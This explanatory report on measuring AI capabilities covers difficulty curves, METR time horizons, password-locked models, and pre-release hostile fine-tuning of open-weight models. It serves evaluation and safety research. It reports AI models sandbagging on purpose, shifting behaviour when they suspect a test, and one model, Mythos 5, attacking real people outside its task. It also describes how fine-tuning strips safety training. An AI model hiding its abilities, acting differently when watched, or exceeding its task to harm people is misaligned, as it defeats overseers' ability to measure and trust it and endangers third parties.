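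This example and its companion, on the propensity to be honest under pressure, are both hypothetical. In the companion, evaluators would vary how strongly the user justifies a request, how urgent the user's need seems, and whether anyone appears to be watching. They would then record whether the model gives disallowed practical advice. This measures compliance more than honesty, since a model can give disallowed advice truthfully or invent a false excuse for refusing. An evaluator who varies *π* carefully can still learn little if *v* is badly chosen. A propensity also may not produce a steadily rising or falling curve, according to the paper, because an incentive can push behaviour in either direction.

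Testing propensities also requires a way to present the incentives to the model. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare this with the situation of a working agent. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its developers will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must answer yes or no. The agent receives lunch plans, file listings and an email that mentions a new version of the model in passing, and it can do anything a computer user can. They argue that answers to the questionnaire are unlikely to represent the agent's behaviour, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

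### What a benchmark average leaves out

Researchers usually report a capability as a single score. For instance, a model might correctly answer 62.5% of the 12,500 competition problems in MATH. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. Someone dips eight indicators in the tea, including a few glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. The chocolate melts, one person flinches, and five of the eight indicators respond in total, so the tester records the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

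This number would rise if the tea were hotter, so it has some value. But it depends on which indicators were available, and it can't be used to predict what would happen in a hotter cup. Similarly, a score of 62.5% could come from a model that fails every long problem or from one that makes careless mistakes on problems of any length. Voudouris and colleagues also cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons.

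They make related criticisms of uplift trials, whose results depend on the people as well as the model, and of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. Red-teamers explore a few conditions where they expect trouble. A success shows that the behaviour is possible, but not whether it takes a contrived prompt or would happen to an ordinary user. The criticism of red-teaming applies mainly to propensities, since one reliable prompt is enough to establish a capability.

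### Item response theory

A more sophisticated method comes from educational testing. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that system *j* succeeds on question *i* is

*p*(*v*ᵢⱼ = 1 | *θ*ⱼ, *b*ᵢ) = exp(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ))

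where *θ*ⱼ is the system's ability and *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

This formula already gives a curve of success against difficulty, but Voudouris and colleagues object to how the difficulties are determined. Most AI studies rate a question as hard because many models failed it, and rate a model as able because it answered questions that others failed. Two questions can have the same difficulty for different reasons, so knowing the difficulty doesn't help someone write a harder question. Researchers also can't place a forbidden weapons task on such a scale, because its position would depend on the results of models that had attempted it.

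They also object that the estimates shift when models join or leave the comparison, although one model's capability can't depend on which others took the test. This is less damaging than it sounds, because if the Rasch model fitted the data exactly, adding an AI model would at most move the zero point of the scale, without changing the differences between the estimates. In practice the fit is never exact, and the AI models in a comparison tend to be few and similar, so the differences can shift too.

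They criticize the use of item response theory without a theory of the task. Psychologists who study working memory, by contrast, can use an account of how distractions interfere with recall to predict which memory tests will be harder, and then use the statistics to refine the measurement.

### A threshold as a point on the curve

Suppose evaluators have a good scale of difficulty, and a model's chance of success at difficulty *d* follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that the Rasch model also uses:

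*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5 × (*d* − 5)))

The model succeeds half the time at difficulty 5, and the slope of 1.5 determines how quickly its success rate falls around that point. Suppose also that better elicitation, perhaps a scaffold that lets the model check its work, raises the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time from 5 to 6.5.

| Difficulty | Success with the original set-up | Success with better elicitation |
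|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 7 | 5% | 32% |
| 8 | 1% | 10% |

If the company sets its threshold at a 20% chance of success on tasks of difficulty 7, the model is well below it in the original set-up and well above it in the other, with the same weights. A benchmark of difficulty-3 tasks would hardly show the change, because the model already scored near the maximum. So the threshold has to specify how much elicitation the evaluators must attempt, as well as the difficulty and the chance of success.

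The midpoint alone is not enough either. Another model might also succeed half the time at difficulty 5 but have a slope of only 0.75. Its chance of success at difficulty 7 would be 18%, compared with 5% for the first model.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a security evaluator would arrive at such a point. The tests have to cover the difficulty at the threshold and somewhat to either side of it, so that evaluators can see a model approaching. The threshold should also be clear enough for experts to agree from the results whether the model has crossed it. In the paper's example, software developers might attack the critical infrastructure they work for. One possible threshold is that a model can write code that spreads from machine to machine inside the network and, with high probability, evades standard security software. Evaluators would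 still have to grade networks by how well defended they are and put a number on "high probability" to turn this threshold into a point on a curve.

### From harmless tasks to forbidden ones

Evaluators can also extend a curve from harmless tasks to dangerous ones with a similar structure, as Voudouris and colleagues suggest. For laboratory work, the shared features might be the number of steps in a procedure and how much the written instructions leave out. Experts could rate a dangerous procedure on these features without showing it to any model, then read the predicted chance of success off the curve.

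The prediction will be right only if the rated features capture everything that makes the dangerous task hard. Voudouris and colleagues say that finding such features is the primary scientific challenge. Suppose a developer removed texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data. The model might complete a twenty-step procedure with a harmless bacterium but fail an equally long one with a pathogen, because it lacked facts that the ratings did not cover. Predictions from the harmless tests would then overestimate the danger, whereas they would underestimate it if the model had memorised the dangerous procedure.

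The model must also try equally hard at the harmless task and the dangerous one. Most models accept the harmless task and refuse the dangerous one, so the extended curve predicts what the model could do if it did not refuse.

Predicting success on tasks harder than those tested assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and even if it does, a small error in a measured success rate can become a large relative error in the prediction. Suppose evaluators can safely test only up to difficulty 5. The model succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks at difficulty 3 and on half the tasks at difficulty 5. A logistic curve through those two points predicts 5% success at difficulty 7. But 95 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%, so the prediction at difficulty 7 could be anywhere from 2% to 11%, even if the midpoint is exactly right. If the threshold were 10% at that difficulty,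 the evaluators could not tell whether the model was above or below it.

### Task length as a scale of difficulty

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has put a curve of this kind to work on a large scale. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the answer is right. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators run a model on each task six times and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

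log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time, *α* reflects how good the model is, and *β* sets how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 24 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

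Evaluators can measure human time without looking at any model's results, which is one of the main demands that Voudouris and colleagues make. It also gives an answer in units that most people understand. In early 2025 the leading models had horizons of about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

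The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks, so few long ones were left to show where it would fail. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only five and used estimated times for the rest. Revising the set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

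ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the effect of errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can tolerate such an error, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. It is a bigger problem for a company whose threshold is a fixed level, because at the current pace a factor of 2.3 amounts to more than four months of progress.

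A horizon also depends on how the evaluators run the model. When METR changed its testing software, two of five models did significantly worse on the same tasks. Preventing a model from reasoning in writing has a far greater effect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon without written reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate uses different tasks, so the comparison with a work week is rough, but the gap is so wide that the different tasks probably don't explain all of it.

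### Whether an hour is always the same distance

On a time-horizon chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two advances are equal on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used a version of item response theory in which a task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes humans, but the relationship need not be linear.

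They found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore progress from two-minute to half-hour tasks in this set with little real improvement. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line method did.

The same analysis raises a problem for extrapolation. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect it. Engineers extending a strength curve can use a theory of materials to predict when it will bend, but evaluators have no comparable theory for a task that takes a month.

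Task length is a weaker measure of difficulty outside software. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time humans needed to answer questions about videos poorly predicted whether a model would succeed. The November update added open-ended tasks whose success is hard to check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The length of the task is unlikely to explain this failure, since the models can finish a week of programming.

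Extending the trend to real work is even riskier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, and the companies measured different work in different ways, but it suggests that a horizon measured on tidy, checkable tasks does not apply to ordinary research.

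### Rating tasks on several demands

Evaluators can use several scales if one leaves out too much. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, introduced 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a given field, or how unusual a question is. A language model used the rubrics to rate thousands of questions from benchmarks. The researchers could then plot each AI model's success against the level of each demand, and define its ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeded half the time.

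They tested 15 language models on 63 kinds of task. The demand levels predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, and on unfamiliar kinds of task they were more accurate than statistical methods that worked directly from the text. Testing a threshold requires this sort of prediction, because the dangerous task is always one the model has not been tested on. The ratings also revealed faults in the benchmarks. For example, one set of civil service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning but also required a lot of specialist knowledge.

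On this approach, a threshold would be a combination of levels, such as high specialist knowledge and moderate reasoning. But a language model assigns the ratings by applying the rubrics, so any consistent misjudgement it makes will distort the scale. The study also tested models that newer ones have long since overtaken, and it used short questions with known answers. It is unclear how to rate a week-long attack on a computer network, in which the demands change from hour to hour and an early mistake can make every later step harder.

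### Does anyone know what makes a task hard?

The method depends on knowing which features of a task make it hard for a model, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody knows this yet. METR ran GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Most of the tasks were therefore either easy or hard for the model, for reasons that human completion time does not capture.

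Voudouris and colleagues reply that discovering the right features is the central task of the new science rather than a flaw in the idea. Early thermometer makers held mistaken theories of heat but still made progress, because they stated their assumptions openly enough for others to correct them. Evaluators can likewise start with hypotheses from cognitive psychology or the theory of computation and revise them as results come in.

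This is a fair answer to someone who thinks measurement is impossible. It also has some support, since the time a task takes humans predicts models' success well across the software tasks as a whole, though nobody would claim that time itself causes the failures. The answer is less useful to a company that has to decide about a release next month. The thermometer took generations to develop, and water boiled the same way throughout. AI models change every few months, and a feature that makes tasks hard for this year's models may not be an obstacle for next year's.

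A company in that position can still use an imperfect scale if it measures how imperfect it is. Nguyen and Fithian plot a band around their curve to show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For a threshold, the tasks at the easy edge of that band matter most, because an attacker needs only one dangerous task that is easier for the model than its rating.

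## Tests on models that hide what they can do

A curve of success against difficulty is accurate only if the model performed as well as it could. Evaluators usually can't check this, because the test is their main evidence of what the model can do. If better prompting raises a score from 40% to 60%, the model's best might be 60% or 90%. Since 2024, researchers have studied this problem by building models with a hidden capability of known size and measuring how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

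### How a password lock works

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the design that most later studies use. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Because the weights are the same in both cases, the lock is a kind of mask on the model's capability.

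Because the researchers have the password, they know what the model can really do. They then try to elicit the capability without the password, and a common way to score the attempt is the share of the hidden gap that it recovers:

*recovery* = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, if a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning recovered 75% of the gap.

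Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. If the task is translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. A password is also reasonable because it contains no information about the task. The definition leaves out anything a model could do only after fine-tuning or with extra tools, so tests on a password-locked model can't measure how much those would add.

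### What a few demonstrations recover

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four kinds of task: writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers from other sources, such as GPT-4. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a full written answer gives the model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

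Training a model on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, often even when each subject had its own password. For example, training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the rest. Demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked did little to help with the locked ones.

Poor demonstrations were a more serious obstacle. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's answers surpassed that model but often stayed well below their own hidden level, however many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous capabilities. The problem is worse for a model that is more capable than anyone who could write demonstrations for it.

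Evaluators who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them, and can train the model by rewarding the good answers it produces. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and code criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it produced few correct solutions to reward.

### Changing activations instead of weights

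Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes as it processes text without changing its weights. They also built a tougher password lock using circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal representations to change when the password is missing. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, the 2025 study found that prompting and fine-tuning could reveal hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests but steering could not. Only fine-tuning worked in code generation, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

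Le and colleagues thought that steering had failed because earlier attempts added a fixed amount to the activations. Their method instead sets the activations along one direction, at a few points in the network, to the value they have when the model answers honestly. They compared it with other methods on eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions.

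| Method | Share of the hidden gap recovered, lowest to highest of eleven models |
|---|---|
| Setting activations to their honest value | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Setting the same activations to zero | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise to the model | 0% to 3% |
| Changing activations in a random direction | 0% to 1% |

As Le and colleagues moved one model's activations from the locked value towards the honest one, its accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 60% of the way along, and then levelled off. A shift that stops short of that point has almost no effect, which is how they explain the earlier failures.

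They also tried the method on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral 7B, and 44% on Gemma 2 9B. An evaluator who relied on the older kind of steering in 2025 might have concluded that the Mistral models lacked the knowledge, but in 2026 the newer method recovered nearly all of it from the same weights. A negative test result can therefore go out of date when elicitation improves, even if the model hasn't changed.

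Le and colleagues recorded a locked model's activations with the password supplied to find out what honest answering looks like inside it. A real evaluator would not have the password, and a version of the method that did not use it recovered only about 28% of the gap.

The method failed on circuit-broken models. On a small one that Le and colleagues built, setting the activations recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. On a circuit-broken model from the 2025 study, the method seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But when they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they put the genuine recovery at 35%. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate how well elicitation works.

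### When fine-tuning recovers little

Fine-tuning did far worse in a study from November 2026. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Each lock came in two versions, one built on the base model and one on the "instruct" model, which has had further training to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after elicitation.

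| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the opening words of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training selected attention heads only | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |
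| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

The attention heads in the fifth row are components that carry information between different parts of a text. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads whose links to related heads weakened most when the model was underperforming. This method, which they developed themselves, was the best form of training on three of the four models.

On the two password-locked models, full fine-tuning did much worse than putting examples in the prompt. The instruct model scored 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model needs some knowledge of the right answers to score that low, so the score was a sign that the lock was still working. There would be no such sign if the lock made the model imitate a weaker one.

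### Why the results differ

No study has changed one factor at a time, so any explanation is partly a guess. The most likely cause is the amount of training data. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations to fine-tune models that were prompted to underperform, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. When Niyigaba and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from four to sixteen for Qwen3-32B, its average accuracy after full fine-tuning rose from 64% to 74%, and the standard deviation between training runs fell from 19 points to 2. If they used equally few demonstrations on the locked Mistral models, the low scores are stronger evidence against using tiny training sets than against fine-tuning itself.

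The subject of the demonstrations may also have mattered. They came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, whereas Le and colleagues describe the released models as locked on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. In a similar case, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on an unlocked subject had little effect. But the examples in the prompts also came from MMLU, and they worked, perhaps because a prompt full of worked examples was too unlike the prompts used to train the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues had guarded against this by training their multiple-choice lock on prompts that already contained a correct example.

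The type of lock also matters, but the types don't fall into a simple order of difficulty. Four demonstrations raised a larger Mistral model's score from 24% to 68% when it had only been prompted to underperform, so a lock trained into the weights may be harder to open than an instruction. Circuit breaking is meant to make a lock harder still to open. Yet on the Mistral base model, full fine-tuning reached 58% with circuit breaking and 28% without it, while Le and colleagues found fine-tuning nearly useless against circuit breaking on a small Qwen model.

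If a developer cites a model's failure after fine-tuning as evidence that the model is below a capability threshold, the developer also needs to report how many demonstrations it used, who or what wrote them, how closely they matched the dangerous task, and how much the results varied between runs.

### Telling sandbaggers from honest models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, worked with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic to find out whether evaluators could detect this themselves. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another team examined them without knowing which were sandbagging.

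Two of the five models hid what they could do. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on a wide range of tasks unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a small change in the indentation of the list of tools it could use. The other three models did not hide their abilities, but two of them had odd habits meant to distract the examiners, such as piling up double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The third, Yew, was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model that the examiners had as a trusted reference. To make it look bigger, the first team had added layers that did nothing.

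In the first phase, the examiners had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and analyse activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. They put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95% because they expected a large model to outperform the reference, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Detectors for signs of deception in the activations flagged Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the examiners did not trust them enough to use them.

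In the second phase the examiners had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. They trained each model they had time for on a single worked example from the relevant test. This restored Cedar's full performance and revealed that it had been sandbagging, but the examiners still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak on an example from the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Training on examples from a different test was effective on Cedar, which held back on most things, but not on models that sandbagged selectively, as Oak did.

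Honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The size of an improvement also did not show how much a model had hidden. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the rest of its 35-point gain must have come from something other than removing the lock.

These false alarms matter less for a capability threshold. If one example raises a model's score by 10 points, the original score understated what the model could readily do, and the company can use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging. It should still confirm that score on new questions, as with the best of many prompts, because the examiners kept whichever stage of training scored highest. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the tested task as a short-term way to remove possible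 sandbagging. They also caution that a study of ten models, counting a practice round, with one team of examiners is too small to estimate how often any method would fail.

### Underperformance that nobody trained in

Researchers trained all the locked models above to underperform. The best-known evidence that a model might do so without such training comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) describes a model that did worse at arithmetic after reading that high scores would trigger unlearning, which is training to remove a skill. Niyigaba and colleagues cite the paper as a case of a model deliberately underperforming without being explicitly told to.

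The test is good evidence that this can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because the researchers gave the model a reason to do badly. They also chose arithmetic, which is easy to check and where a surprising drop stands out, whereas nobody knows in advance how well a new model should do at designing a pathogen.

Models can also underperform without any strategy. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Taylor and colleagues suggest two ways a developer could cause hidden underperformance by mistake. It might try to erase dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or train a model to stop refusing and get poor answers instead. In each case the evaluator would see a low score and no refusal, as with a password-locked model.

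Le and colleagues studied a case between a password lock and spontaneous sandbagging. They used rewards to train a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. They varied the wording of the cue in training and used new wording in the test, so the model could not rely on one fixed phrase. The model scored 85% without the cue and 4% with it. Setting its activations to the values they take when it answers honestly closed nearly all of the gap. But when the researchers trained models to write free-form answers, the underperformance was spread over the whole text. In three of four usable training runs, the method could not undo it without damaging the model's writing.

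### Models that recognise tests

A model can sandbag selectively only if it has some cue for when to do so, and current models often notice that they may be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, with another model judging the results. These audits examine how a model chooses to behave, so the figures bear directly on propensities but only indirectly on capability scores, because a model can suspect that it is being tested and still do its best.

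Cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suspecting a test does not always make a model hold back, and the suspicion can be wrong. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

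To learn whether signs of an evaluation change a model's capability scores, testers would have to give it the same tasks with and without those signs. The 85% and 4% from Le and colleagues' trained model are an extreme example of the difference such a comparison could reveal. A small difference would be reassuring only if the version without those signs looked like ordinary use to the model.

### From artificial locks to natural sandbagging

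Locked models are most informative when an elicitation method fails on them. Cedar had the capability, but 160 hours of work, including extensive prompting, did not reveal it. That failure would be a reason to distrust negative results even if no model ever sandbagged spontaneously.

Success on a locked model is harder to interpret. Greenblatt and colleagues give reasons why natural sandbagging might be more difficult to undo than a password lock. The lock may be a simple rule inside the model, whereas a natural cause could depend on the context in complicated ways. In most of their experiments, they also trained the model to perform well on the task and then locked it, which may have left the skill unusually easy to recover. And a locked model still attempts the task, though badly, which gives training by reward something to reinforce. In a toy experiment, small networks that learned the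 lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that learned it later.

Le and colleagues provide more direct evidence that results may not carry over from one cause of underperformance to another. The direction in a model's activations that unlocked one subject also worked for others, so a direction found with school science questions could reveal hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But a direction found in a model prompted to fail recovered about 0% of the performance gap when the cause was a password lock. Spontaneous sandbagging would be another cause, and nobody has shown that the method works on it.

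Natural sandbagging may be easier to catch than trained sandbagging in one respect. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models didn't need to reason about when to underperform, because training had built the behaviour in. A model that works out for itself that it should fail might write down its reasoning, where a monitor could read it. Developers can't count on this lasting, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

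A developer can still use a password lock to check its own testing. It could lock a copy of the model it is about to assess, have a team that doesn't know the password try to elicit the capability, and publish the share they recover alongside the main result. If the team recovers only half of a capability known to be there, a low score on the original model is weak evidence that it is below the threshold. Recovering all of it rules out one way for the test to fail, but a model that sandbags for a different reason could still go undetected.

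## Fine-tuning an open-weight model before its release: gpt-oss

Fine-tuning can bring out capabilities that a model does not otherwise show. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can train the model further, and some people will train it to do things the developer tried to prevent. The developer therefore has to consider the retrained copies as well as the model it tested when deciding whether to publish.

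### Putting a budget in the definition

One proposal for AI safety standards builds modification into the definition of a capability. Roughly:

*A model has a capability if it already shows the behaviour, or if someone with unrestricted access and a budget below X could get it to, with the help of any other software.*

Under this definition, a filter or refusal training makes no difference if removing it costs less than X. It also doesn't matter whether the original weights had the skill or only a second-order disposition to acquire it, as long as acquiring it is cheap enough.

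The budget makes a claim about fine-tuning testable. Suppose the claim is that someone could train a model to write exploits for under a million dollars. If evaluators do it for $300,000, they have shown that the claim is true. If they spend the whole million and fail, they have tested only one team's plan, and a team with better data might have succeeded for the same money.

X also has an upper limit, the cost of training an equally good model from scratch. Anyone who could afford that wouldn't need the published weights, so nearly every model would meet the definition if X were higher.

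### Who sets the budget, and why it has to change

The right X depends on how much money the people seeking the capability have and how much they would gain from it. A criminal gang that expects to earn $10 million from a hacking tool might spend several million dollars building it. A small extremist group may have only a few thousand dollars, however badly it wants a weapon.

Money is one of six attributes that Zhang (2026) uses to describe attackers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The others are technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure and time. He wants developers to set these assumptions before they test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then assume an attacker with slightly too little money to achieve them.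 Developers are also poorly placed to set X alone, because they gain from a low figure and governments probably know more about the resources of criminals and hostile states.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. They point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The budget of the richest group that might share its work is therefore a better figure for X than the budget of a typical user.

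An X fixed in dollars also needs regular revision, because modifying a model gets cheaper as hardware, training methods and scaffolds improve. If the cost of a given result halved every year, a modification that cost $4 million when the model came out would cost $500,000 three years later. Running a model gets cheaper too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that open models now match closed systems from several months earlier on hacking tasks and cost much less to run. Stronger models also become available to generate training data, and in January 2026, researchers found that the outputs of safeguarded models can raise the capability of open ones.

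### Why the test has to come before release

A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. People were downloading that model over 3 million times a month, and although OpenAI could stop distributing the file, it cannot recall the copies.

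Publishing the weights also removes most of the safeguards a company normally relies on. Users can switch off any separate filter, and nobody can monitor what they do. Only the safety training in the weights remains. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo this training, and that even ordinary, harmless datasets weaken it, though to a lesser extent. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo it.

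Later attempts to make safety training more durable have had limited success. Developers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues looked at tests by other research groups and found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. Any defence gives way with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the researchers argue that developers can only hope to make the attack demanding enough.

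Still, developers had commonly judged open-weight models by how often they refused dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported having tested it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

### What OpenAI tried

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe that test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. They assumed that this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which keeps X below its natural ceiling. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

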